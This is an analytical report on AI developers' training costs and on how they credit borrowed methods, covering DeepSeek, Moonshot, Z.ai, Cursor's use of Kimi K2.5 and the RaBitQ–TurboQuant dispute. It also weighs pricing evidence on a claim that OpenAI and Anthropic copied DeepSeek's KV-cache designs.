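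In the transcript published in Sherwood News' *Google is the latest to praise and criticize DeepSeek*, Hassabis said Google saw no techniques it hadn't "seen before or haven't invented before". Google could have "seen" MLA by only reading DeepSeek's own V2 paper, so the remark doesn't establish that Google had invented anything similar.

DeepSeek also claimed to be first, describing V3 in its report as the first validation of 8-bit training on an extremely large model. Patel and colleagues objected that leading American labs had trained this way for some time, but did not name the labs. Both claims could be right if the American labs had kept their results private. Dated logs or code, or testimony from people who had done the work, could support a claim of earlier private use, but neither Chen nor Hassabis offered such evidence.

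### One training run and a research programme

Many people read the $5.576 million as the cost of creating DeepSeek's models, or even R1 alone. Critics countered with estimates of everything the company owned. On 31 January, Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They put its total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

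Amodei also cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, which he valued at about $1 billion, and concluded that its total spending was not vastly different from that of American labs. He warned that the number might be wrong and corrected his earlier statements that all the chips were H100s. His breakdown of the chips came from SemiAnalysis, so the two estimates are not independent.

Patel and colleagues' estimate is compatible with DeepSeek's $6 million figure, which they called "wrong". The servers they counted last for years, and DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, which used them for trading. If 50,000 chips ran for a year, they would supply 438 million chip-hours, and V3's training run would use 0.6 percent of that.

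The research behind V3 probably cost much more than its final run and much less than all those servers. Denain and Wu estimated the share of R&D compute that final training runs took at OpenAI and MiniMax. If V3's final run took a share between those two, DeepSeek's R&D compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million at $2 per GPU-hour. This is only an illustration, and it excludes salaries and any data DeepSeek bought.

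### What came out later

The first version of the R1 paper gave no compute figure. Patel and colleagues inferred that DeepSeek had left it out because it would have revealed more chips than the company had suggested. In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version whose supplementary material included the figure. R1-Zero took 101,000 H800 hours, R1 took 41,000, and creating training examples took 5,000, for a total of $294,000 at $2 an hour. Both training runs used 512 chips, a quarter of V3's cluster.

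These figures fit Amodei's guess that producing R1 from V3 had been very cheap, and they count against the reason Patel and colleagues gave for DeepSeek's silence. By this count, the final runs of V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million, so "under $6 million" was close to right for those runs. But the figures again omit DeepSeek's preliminary work with a smaller model on older A100 chips, and they do not settle how many chips the company had. In the same material, DeepSeek denied that it had intentionally trained on OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of pretraining.

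Other developers' figures make DeepSeek's look less exceptional. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and about 258,000 H800 hours for the reinforcement learning stage of MiniMax-M1. The H800 has the same computing power as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The models differ too much in design to compare their efficiency directly, but an American developer had now reported a training run that used roughly as many GPU hours as V3's.

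OpenAI had the first reasoning model, but DeepSeek published a method that others could use. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Huan Sun, who thought R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

DeepSeek has since sought far more money than its early training runs cost. In September 2026 it was finalising a $7.5 billion fundraising, according to The Information's *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. In October, Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) relayed a report that the target had doubled and that computing power was the main priority. DeepSeek did not comment. These sums are consistent with Amodei's prediction that developers would put efficiency gains into larger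 models instead of smaller budgets, though they are not evidence of what DeepSeek had spent by January 2025.

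## When do developers name the rival whose method they use?

After DeepSeek released R1, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all commented on it, but none named a DeepSeek method that their own company would adopt. Technical reports are a better place to look for credit. Developers that release open weights usually publish a report with a list of references, and outsiders can compare the design it describes with the model itself.

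### Credit in technical reports

Moonshot gave DeepSeek unusually clear credit. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on its trillion-parameter model, Moonshot wrote that the architecture "follows a similar design to DeepSeek-V3" and compared the two in a table. Both models have 61 layers and use eight experts for each token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. Moonshot increased the total number of experts from 256 to 384 because its experiments showed that more experts lowered the loss for the same computation. It also cut the number of attention heads from 128 to 64. Keeping 128 would have improved the loss by about 1 percent but added 83 percent to the inference computation for a text of 128,000 tokens.

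Moonshot took its optimizer, Muon, from work that Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024. In a mid-sized trial with Muon, some attention scores grew past 1,000, which can make training unstable. The usual remedy does not work with multi-head latent attention (MLA), the DeepSeek cache design that K2 also uses. Moonshot therefore added QK-Clip, which shrinks the relevant weights whenever a score exceeds a limit. It named the combination MuonClip, and readers of the report can easily tell what the company borrowed from what it added.

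Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, acknowledged in the abstract of *GLM-5* (2026) that its model uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which selects the earlier tokens that seem relevant and computes attention only for those. Z.ai first tried several alternatives on a smaller model, but all of them lost accuracy at finding details in long texts. It then converted GLM-5 to DSA with 20 billion tokens of extra training, compared with the 943.7 billion that DeepSeek had used. Crediting a rival in this way gives away information, since competitors now know that DSA works in a second large model and that the conversion can take little extra training.

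Other credits are easier to miss. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax cites "Dai et al., 2024" for its use of many small experts, and only readers who recognise the reference will know that it is a DeepSeek paper. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model developed under a South Korean government programme, cites DeepSeek's work for MLA and Moonshot's findings for the choice of 64 attention heads. A.X K2 also has the same number of layers and experts as DeepSeek-V3. By contrast, *K2-Horizon* (2026), on another open model family, credits even copied dimensions, stating that three of the family's models have the depth, width and attention-head layout of three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series.

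DeepSeek also borrowed a design for its September 2026 model. The network is split into two halves, and the upper half builds most of its cache from the lower half's final output, which saves nearly half the computation of reading a prompt. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes this design as "inspired by YOCO", a 2024 proposal from researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University, and explains what DeepSeek changed. DeepSeek (2026) presented the design to customers on its website as a "New Causal Encoder–Decoder architecture". Both descriptions are defensible, but only the paper credits the earlier work.

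In the same report, DeepSeek describes applying Muon separately to the weights of each attention head and writes that the technique's advantage "is also validated in" Z.ai's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Z.ai had described essentially the same technique seven months earlier, in February 2026. This credit doesn't make clear whether DeepSeek got the idea from Z.ai or had it independently.

Credit can also be indirect. DeepSeek cites its own paper on "manifold-constrained hyper-connections" for the connections between layers in its new model. That paper cites the original hyper-connections, which ByteDance researchers published in 2024. A reader who checks only the new model's references could conclude that the whole idea was DeepSeek's.

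### What OpenAI cited for gpt-oss

OpenAI normally publishes little about its architectures, but it had to describe gpt-oss because it was releasing the weights. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites sources for most parts of the design, including the mixture of experts, the 4-bit number format, RMSNorm normalisation, the SwiGLU activation function and the encoding of token positions. It also cites the source of grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share one key and one value. Google researchers had published both SwiGLU and grouped-query attention, so OpenAI was crediting a direct rival, although for methods the whole field had used for years.

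The card is much less informative about training. OpenAI does not name the optimizer or explain how it spread work evenly across the experts. It gives the amount of training text only as "trillions of tokens" and says the text focuses on science, coding and general knowledge. For the later training stages, it used techniques "similar" to those behind its closed model o3, whose recipe it has not published. Unlike the reports on K2 and GLM-5, the card includes no experiments comparing the chosen design with alternatives.

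OpenAI therefore credited mainly the parts that anyone could identify by loading the model. Exceptions include its citation of FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention that can't be detected from the weights. OpenAI would have the same reason to omit its own methods, so the omissions are not evidence that it borrowed an optimizer or a training recipe from a rival.

The table gives eight examples of credited borrowing.

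| Component and originator | Adopter | What the design shows | How the adopter credited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 architecture (DeepSeek) | Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | Same number of layers and active experts; more experts in total, fewer attention heads | Called the designs similar and compared them in a table |
| Muon optimizer (Jordan and colleagues) | Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | Nothing directly, since weights do not identify the optimizer | Cited the source and kept the name |
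| Sparse attention (DeepSeek) | GLM-5 (Z.ai) | An added component selects the earlier tokens to use | Named it in the abstract and introduction |
| MLA (DeepSeek) | A.X K2 | Compressed cache; layer and expert counts also match V3's | Cited the source |
| Fine-grained experts (DeepSeek) | MiniMax-M2 | 256 experts, eight active | Cited the source by author names only |
| Qwen3 dimensions (Alibaba) | K2-Horizon | Same depth, width and attention-head layout in three models | Named the three Qwen3 models |
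| YOCO (Microsoft and Tsinghua) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Upper half builds most of its cache from the lower half's output | Called its design "inspired by" YOCO |
| Grouped-query attention (Google) | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 64 query heads share eight keys and values | Cited the source by number |

We cannot tell from these examples how often developers give credit. In most of them, the borrowing is easy to find because the developer credited it, so a list made this way will contain few uncredited cases.

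### What citation counts miss

A more systematic approach is to list every method in a model and trace its origin. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) does this for the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including methods carried over from earlier versions. It catalogues 36 innovations. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 in DeepSeek-V3. Barnett warns that developers are more likely to cite work from their own organisation, and concludes that the catalogue probably overstates the Chinese share of innovations.

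The bias is plausible, but five in 17, or 29 percent, does not prove it, because a company that had invented much of its own model would also have a high share. For comparison, the catalogue lists 24 innovations for the Llama models, and Meta researchers developed at least four of them, or 17 percent. DeepSeek may cite itself more readily than Meta does, or it may have invented more of what it used.

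DeepSeek's share also depends on what counts as a separate innovation. Two of its five are follow-ups to other companies' work. One is its test of fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to fill a gap in a text. OpenAI researchers had published that method in 2022. The other is its version of multi-token prediction, which Meta researchers had published earlier in 2024. If we merge each follow-up with the original, 15 methods remain and three are DeepSeek's, so its share falls to 20 percent.

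A catalogue based on citations will also miss methods that developers consider too familiar to cite. Barnett lists RMSNorm and SwiGLU for Llama but not for DeepSeek-V3, which uses both. A count also gives every entry equal weight, so the transformer, without which neither model would exist, counts the same as a method for removing duplicate lines from training text.

A citation shows that a developer knew about a piece of work by a certain date and was willing to acknowledge it. If the developer also says it used the method, as Moonshot did with Muon, the citation is good evidence of borrowing. A missing citation is much weaker evidence, because the developer may have worked independently, thought the method too well known to mention, or preferred not to name the source. Counts also give no information about closed models, which Barnett had to leave out.

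### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor, was late in naming the model it had built on. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a coding model it had made by further training the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor advertised the model's "frontier-level coding intelligence". According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, the launch materials presented it as a new Cursor model and did not name an outside base. Reusing a whole model in this way borrows more directly than rebuilding a published method.

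VentureBeat reports that a developer who posts as Fynn discovered this within hours. Fynn routed the editor's traffic through a local server and read the requests it sent. The model identifier in those requests included "kimi-k2p5-rl", and Fynn's post about it drew 2.6 million views. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, confirmed the finding the same day, and Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss". Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model, with the rest going into Cursor's own training. That figure supports Cursor's claim to have done substantial work, but it doesn't measure how much of Composer 2's ability came from Kimi.

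Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, saying it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation". It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. Moonshot had good reason to be pleased, since being used in a well-known American product was good publicity for the quality of its model.

VentureBeat suggests two reasons for Cursor's initial silence. Investors valued the company at $29.3 billion partly as a research lab, and a Chinese base model could worry government and corporate customers. Both reasons are inferences, and Sanger called the omission a mistake. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), also from March, names Kimi K2.5 and says Cursor chose it for its results on internal coding tests and its performance in use. Cursor disclosed the Kimi base when it launched Composer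 2.5 in May, according to Digital Applied (2026).

### Licences that require credit

Cursor may also have had a legal duty to name Kimi. The K2.5 licence, like K2's, required any product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Cursor announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue exceeded $1 billion, or more than $80 million a month. VentureBeat concluded that Cursor might not have met the requirement at first. But Cursor had access through a commercial partnership, and a separate contract can replace the terms of a public licence. Outsiders can't tell whether Cursor broke any rule without seeing that contract.

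Clauses like this are controversial among open-source developers. Three days after K2's release, Maffulli (2025) raised the wording on an open-source licensing mailing list in *A new kind of badgeware license?* "Badgeware" is an unflattering name for software whose licence requires companies to display the original maker's name or logo. The forum commenter satvikpendem argued that K2 was not open source because the licence restricted large users. Another commenter compared the clause to Meta's licence for Llama, which requires a "Built with Llama" notice and has special terms for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

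Moonshot credited DeepSeek for K2's architecture even though no license clause required it to. Moonshot had trained K2 itself instead of starting from DeepSeek's weights.

### RaBitQ and TurboQuant

Google's TurboQuant paper mentioned an earlier method, RaBitQ, and the dispute was about whether it treated that work fairly. TurboQuant is a quantization method, which saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits, and developers can use it to shrink a KV cache. It first applies a random rotation to each vector (a list of numbers), which spreads the vector's large values over all its coordinates so that rounding causes less error. RaBitQ, which academic researchers released in 2024 for searching large collections of vectors, also uses a random rotation.

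The first author of RaBitQ, Jianyang Gao of ETH Zurich, made the complaint public after the machine learning conference ICLR accepted the TurboQuant paper in January 2026. Gao objects in *TurboQuant and RaBitQ* to how the TurboQuant paper describes RaBitQ, compares the two methods' theoretical guarantees and reports the experiments. Gao also writes that the RaBitQ team pointed out these problems by email before the TurboQuant team submitted the paper to ICLR.

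The most concrete objection is to the experiments. According to a timeline published by BestHub, TurboQuant tested a Python version of RaBitQ on a single processor core and its own method on an Nvidia A100 chip. An A100 can do thousands of calculations at once, so a difference in speed would reveal little about the methods themselves. The timeline also shows that TurboQuant's second author, Majid Daliri, asked the RaBitQ team for help reproducing their method in January 2025, three months before the TurboQuant paper appeared. A reviewer later noticed the overlap and asked for a fuller comparison, which the authors reportedly did not provide.

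Daliri answered on OpenReview, where ICLR publishes its reviews. Machine Heart's *TurboQuant’s Alleged Misconduct* reports Daliri as saying that TurboQuant does not build on RaBitQ and that random rotation was a standard technique before either method existed. If rotation was already standard, its use in both methods is weak evidence of copying, because both teams could have taken it from the same older literature. The request for help shows that Daliri knew about RaBitQ, but not that TurboQuant's central idea came from it.

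Daliri's argument about origins does not address the complaint about the experiments. Even if the Google team had invented every part of TurboQuant independently, it should still have tested the closest earlier method fairly, or at least told readers clearly that the hardware differed.

### Why developers give credit

Visible weights help explain the gpt-oss citations, but not why Moonshot credited Muon, since nobody could have identified the optimizer from K2's weights. Academic norms explain that better, because researchers write technical reports for other researchers, who know the literature and expect to see it cited. In launch announcements, which have a different audience, Cursor didn't mention Kimi, and DeepSeek called its YOCO-inspired design new. One exception is Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2*, a launch post for the general public, which said that the model scaled up an earlier one with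 an architecture similar to DeepSeek-V3's.

Giving credit can also help the borrower, because a developer has to name the original design to claim an improvement on it. Z.ai credited DeepSeek when it reported changing the way DeepSeek's models draft several tokens at once. In Z.ai's own test, GLM-5 averaged 2.76 accepted tokens per step, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Exposure got results fastest in the Cursor case, where an acknowledgement followed within hours and the next launch named the base model. The licence clause was already in place but had not produced a public credit at launch. But Fynn succeeded only because Cursor had left a revealing name in traffic that users could intercept. The RaBitQ researchers could press their complaint because they had dated papers, public code and their own emails, and because Google had published a paper they could check. A developer that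 rebuilds a rival's method inside its own model, and publishes neither a report nor the weights, is much less likely to face either kind of challenge.

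## Can outsiders tell what closed developers borrow and what they keep secret?

Outsiders can compare the architectures of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, but not those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models. They can still see how the closed models score on tests and what the companies charge for them. Researchers at MIT have used test scores to estimate how much of a developer's efficiency comes from its own methods. In September 2026, a blogger used prices to argue that OpenAI and Anthropic had both copied DeepSeek's cache designs without saying so.

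### Estimating a "secret sauce" from test scores

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, gathered data on 809 models that developers released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took most of the scores from a public leaderboard of open-weight models. For each model they recorded its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and calculated its training compute as six FLOP per parameter per token. They then fitted this equation:

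ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, corrected for guessing. Ten times more compute adds 0.789, which would raise a model's corrected accuracy from 50 to 69 percent. The period effect measures what all developers gained over time. The developer effect measures a company's lasting advantage over small developers, and the remainder is specific to each model.

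An effect's equivalent in compute is ten raised to the power of the effect divided by 0.789. The period effect for models from July 2024 to March 2025 is 0.692, which means that a developer working between October 2022 and September 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to reach the same score. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so shared progress was roughly 3.5-fold a year, a little below the fourfold annual trend that Amodei assumed when he judged DeepSeek-V3.

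The same conversion gives the developers' advantages. An effect is statistically clear if it is at least about twice its standard error.

| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Advantage in compute over small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61× |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60.5× |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23× |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13× |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10× |
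| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9× |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7× |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6× |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5× |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3× |

The widely quoted figure of 61 therefore compares Nvidia with small developers, many of them non-profit, rather than with another frontier developer. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too uncertain to show any advantage over small developers. OpenAI's 95 percent interval runs from about one-fifth to about 550 times small developers' efficiency.

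DeepSeek ranks last of the ten, which is surprising because its efficiency alarmed investors in January 2025. One reason may be that the equation counts only FLOP, so it leaves out DeepSeek's savings from 8-bit arithmetic. The equation may also overstate the efficiency of companies that train small models with help from larger ones, because Mertens and colleagues count a teacher model as part of the secret sauce. Nvidia's Minitron 4B is the smallest model from a major developer in the data to reach a corrected score of 15 percent. Its recorded compute, 10^21.4 FLOP, would cover only about 100 billion tokens of training. Nvidia made it by cutting down a much larger model and distilling that model's abilities into it, but the recorded compute doesn't include the larger model's training.

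The compute figures for closed models are guesses. Mertens and colleagues took parameter and token counts for 16 models from LifeArchitect.ai, so any errors in those counts carry over into their results. If OpenAI had used a third of the compute those counts imply, its estimated advantage would be about three times as large.

Those guesses also affect the study's findings on the strongest models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 88 percent of GPT-4.5's performance to its compute, against 77 percent for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period. They estimate that compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the two. Without the models taken from LifeArchitect.ai, the best recent model in the data is DeepSeek-V3, and the growth is only about 80-fold. They still find that compute was the main source of progress at the frontier, but how much more it contributed than better methods depends heavily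 on an unconfirmed number.

Even the estimate of shared progress depends on the sample. The conversion gives a factor of 2.2 instead of 7.5 when it uses the coefficients for the ten major developers alone, and that estimate isn't statistically clear. It gives about 51 for the larger half of those developers' models. The models also aren't independent, since 770 of those on the leaderboard derive from 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models such as o1, and their data end in March 2025.

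Better data would fix some of this, but it would not distinguish borrowed methods from secret ones. If OpenAI silently adopted a DeepSeek method, the gain would appear as shared progress if everybody else adopted it too, but would be attributed to OpenAI's own secret methods if no other company did.

A single borrowed method would also be hard to notice. A method that doubled a model's effective compute would raise a score of 50 percent to 56 percent, an increase of 0.24 in log-odds. After accounting for compute, date and developer, Mertens and colleagues find a 41-fold difference in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the major developers' models, which is about five times the method's effect in log-odds.

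### How DeepSeek shrank the KV cache

Outsiders can't detect better caching from test scores, because a smaller KV cache makes a model cheaper to serve but not more accurate. DeepSeek has worked on its cache for several generations of models. Its report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists three ways to save memory: make each cache entry smaller, store fewer entries for the same text, or let several layers share the same entries. Combining these methods multiplies their savings.

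DeepSeek's first large model, V1, had 67 billion parameters and 95 layers. For each token, every layer stored eight keys and eight values, each made up of 128 two-byte numbers. That makes 95 × 16 × 128 × 2 = 389,120 bytes per token, or 389 GB per million tokens.

Starting with DeepSeek-V2, multi-head latent attention (MLA) made cache entries smaller by compressing them. V3.2 added DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which reduced computation but not memory use, because the model still had to keep every token's entry in case a later token attended to it.

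V4 reduced the number of cache entries. In compressed sparse attention, the model uses learned weights to merge small, partly overlapping groups of neighbouring tokens into one entry each. A small component called an indexer scores the merged entries, and the model reads only the highest-scoring ones. Some layers instead use heavily compressed attention, which merges more tokens into each entry. All layers also keep full entries for a short window of recent tokens. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* puts the cache of the smaller V4 model, V4-Flash, at 7 percent of the size of V3.2's.

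V4.1-Flash lets layers share entries. DeepSeek assigns most of its 40 layers to one of three modes. In Full mode, a layer builds its own entries and selects which to read. In Reindex mode, it makes a new selection from an earlier layer's entries. In Reuse mode, it uses both the entries and the selection from an earlier layer. DeepSeek also stores the shared entries with 4-bit numbers, whereas V4 used 8 bits for most of them.

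| Model | Cache per million tokens | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V1 | 389.12 GB | Starting point |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.07 GB | One compressed vector per layer (MLA) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.51 GB | Several tokens merged into one entry |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 GB | Entries shared across layers and stored in 4 bits |

The settings in DeepSeek's report confirm the last figure. Only four layers build shared entries. Three are in the lower half of the network and each store one entry for every two tokens, while the fourth, in the upper half, stores one per token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 356 bytes, with 288 for 512 four-bit numbers and their scaling factors and 68 for a key for the indexer. The cache therefore takes 890 bytes per token, or 890 MB per million tokens, which is 437 times less than V1's.

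The reduction is real, but the comparison overstates it. V1 could read only about 4,000 tokens at a time, so nobody ever ran it with a 389 GB cache. The 890 bytes also exclude the window of recent tokens, which holds 128 per layer. If each entry takes about 512 bytes, the window adds about 2.6 MB. That hardly matters for a million-token document, but it is about as large as the shared cache for a 3,000-token chat.

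Some of DeepSeek's changes save resources other than cache memory. Splitting V4.1-Flash into two halves reduces the computation needed to process a prompt, but it doesn't save cache memory on its own. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) points out that each upper layer would still store its own keys and values.

DeepSeek also cut the size of its on-disk cache, which holds customers' earlier text for at least 72 hours. In V4, the windows of recent tokens took up almost half of that storage. V4.1-Flash stores these windows only for minutes and recomputes them approximately if a customer returns later. Together with the smaller shared entries, this reduces disk storage to about an eighth.

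### The claim that Anthropic and OpenAI copied it

On 29 September 2026, insufferable.dev's *The AI Race Just Got Awkward* claimed that DeepSeek's cache methods were "shamelessly copied without acknowledgement" in two new models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Its evidence was that cached-input prices fell by 60 percent at Anthropic and 80 percent at OpenAI. The blogger also interpreted the companies' quiet launches as a sign of embarrassment.

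A cached-input price, which Anthropic calls a cache-read price, is what a customer pays when a model rereads text that the company has already processed and stored. It matters most for agents, which reread their whole history at every step. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens to the cache, rereads them in each of 50 steps and produces 1,000 tokens of output per step. This would cost about $4.40 with Opus 5, including $2.50 for rereading, and $2.50 with Opus 5.5, including $1 for rereading.

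The companies' own pages confirm the new prices. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* lists cache reads at $0.20 per million tokens, 60 percent less than for Opus 5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists cached input at $0.10.

OpenAI's cached-input price fell by 80 percent only if GPT-6.1 Sol is compared with the July price of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had since cut the older model's price from $0.50 to $0.40, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), a post on its developer forum, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* confirms the lower figure. The fall was 75 percent from that lower price and 50 percent from the price of GPT-6 Sol, the model that GPT-6.1 Sol directly upgraded.

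| Model and date of price (2026) | Input | Cached input | Cached as share of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, before 22 September | $5.00 | $0.50 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | $4.00 | $0.20 | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | $5.00 | $0.50 | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 21 August | $4.00 | $0.40 | 10% |
| GPT-6 Sol, 22 September | $2.00 | $0.20 | 10% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 29 September | $2.00 | $0.10 | 5% |

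Most of OpenAI's reduction in the price of cached text came from a general cut in its input price. Until late September, the company charged a tenth of the normal input price for cached text, a discount described in an OpenAI announcement that Willison quotes. When it lowered the input price from $5 to $2, the cached price therefore fell from $0.50 to $0.20. Only the later cut to $0.10 made cached text cheaper relative to new text.

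Anthropic and OpenAI both went from 10 percent to exactly 5 percent within a week. Their models and hardware differ, so they would be unlikely to arrive at the same ratio if they had set prices from costs alone. OpenAI may simply have matched Anthropic's discount. It kept the ratio at 10 percent for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna, which it sold alongside GPT-6.1 Sol. A new cache design in GPT-6.1 Sol could explain the difference, but so could a decision to compete for agent developers with that one model.

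### What the dates rule out

DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 10 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) is dated twelve days later, 22 September, and mentions that outside organisations had already tested the model. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, nineteen days after V4.1-Flash (Schenck, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, 2026).

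Neither company could have built DeepSeek's newest architecture into a model in twelve days, because its layers learn to share cache entries during training. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI allows about three months for a follower's new training run. DeepSeek added 4-bit storage of its main cache only after pretraining, so a company could adopt changes like that faster. But twelve days would still leave almost no time to adapt the model, test it and send it to outside evaluators.

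Anthropic had also cut a cache price before V4.1-Flash appeared. In *Claude Opus 5.5*, Vonk (2026) recalls writing, about three weeks before 23 September, that cache reads had become four times cheaper with Claude Fable 5.1 while other token prices stayed the same. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) also dates Fable 5.1 to a few weeks before Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1's cache reads cost $0.25 per million tokens, or 2.5 percent of the normal input price, a deeper discount than either model in the accusation received.

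The blogger's account is therefore wrong about "the latest" DeepSeek methods, but earlier ones could have reached the American companies in time. MLA had been public since May 2024. S5 Labs' *Compressed Sparse Attention* (2026), a guide to V4's attention design, appeared on 13 May 2026, more than four months before Opus 5.5. The maintainers of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, had also explained the V4 design and written their own code to run it. Engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic could have studied the guide and vLLM's explanation and code.

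### Other reasons for a lower price

A large fall in cached-input prices does not prove that a company has adopted a new architecture. On 30 July, OpenAI cut all prices for GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80 percent without changing the model. The price of cached input fell from $0.10 to $0.02. This reduction was as large as the one the blogger treated as proof, and it came six weeks before V4.1-Flash.

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026) credits the lower prices to years of improvements in how the company builds and serves its models. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the low-level code that runs on the chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20 percent. Its experiments also made token generation over 15 percent more efficient. If these savings were separate, they would together lower the cost of generating a token by about 30 percent. The rest of Luna's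 80 percent price cut must have come from improvements that OpenAI did not quantify, or from a smaller profit margin.

OpenAI also said that improvements to inference and caching explained the lower prices of GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which launched on 22 September (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). This supports the idea that cache work helped, but does not show whether OpenAI changed the models' architecture, stored its caches more cheaply or reused them for more requests. Anthropic's page for Opus 5.5 gives no technical reason for the lower cache price. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that the company had also disclosed little about how it built the previous model.

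Either company could have arrived at a smaller cache without DeepSeek. In 2023, Google researchers published grouped-query attention, which shrinks each layer's cache entries. DeepSeek cites a 2024 paper by Brandon and colleagues for the idea of sharing a cache between layers. An American developer whose model shares a cache could therefore have taken the idea from the same paper or thought of it independently. DeepSeek's contribution was to combine the methods and publish evidence that they work in a large model.

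Hardware can also make caches cheaper. Chips with more memory can each keep more conversations loaded, and cheaper disks reduce the cost of storing text between requests. OpenAI says it matches each workload to the systems that suit it best. Neither company has published how much of its September price cuts came from new equipment.

A price can also fall while costs stay the same. Suppose it costs Anthropic $0.10 to serve a million cached tokens. Its gross margin would be 80 percent at the old price of $0.50 and 50 percent at $0.20. The $0.10 figure is hypothetical because outsiders don't know the real cost.

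Both companies had reduced prices on existing models that summer. On 10 August, Anthropic made permanent an introductory price of $2 for input and $10 for output, which it had planned to raise to $3 and $15 (*Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026). OpenAI presented its August cut for GPT-5.6 Sol as a promotion lasting at least three months. The cloud company Vercel halved that new price for its customers for several weeks, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol is now 50% off a lower price*.

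Competition gives developers a direct reason to cut prices. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that cheaper Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) mentioned growing competition from Anthropic and Chinese models. In September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol the same input and output prices as Claude Sonnet 5. DeepSeek may therefore have helped to lower American prices as one of several competitors, even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic used its methods.

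The September prices are consistent with the companies having borrowed from DeepSeek, but they add little evidence for it because they could easily have been the same without borrowing. The companies' strong incentive to use any method that lowers their inference costs is a better reason to suspect it. OpenAI and Anthropic probably evaluated at least some of DeepSeek's earlier methods, but we do not know whether they used any in Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol.

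### OpenAI's reported halving of inference costs

The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* (2026) reported a large saving at OpenAI in mid-2026, before the company lowered Luna's price. On the outlet's 30 June show, its reporter Stephanie Palazzolo discussed what the programme description called "secret internal optimizations" that had cut inference costs by more than half.

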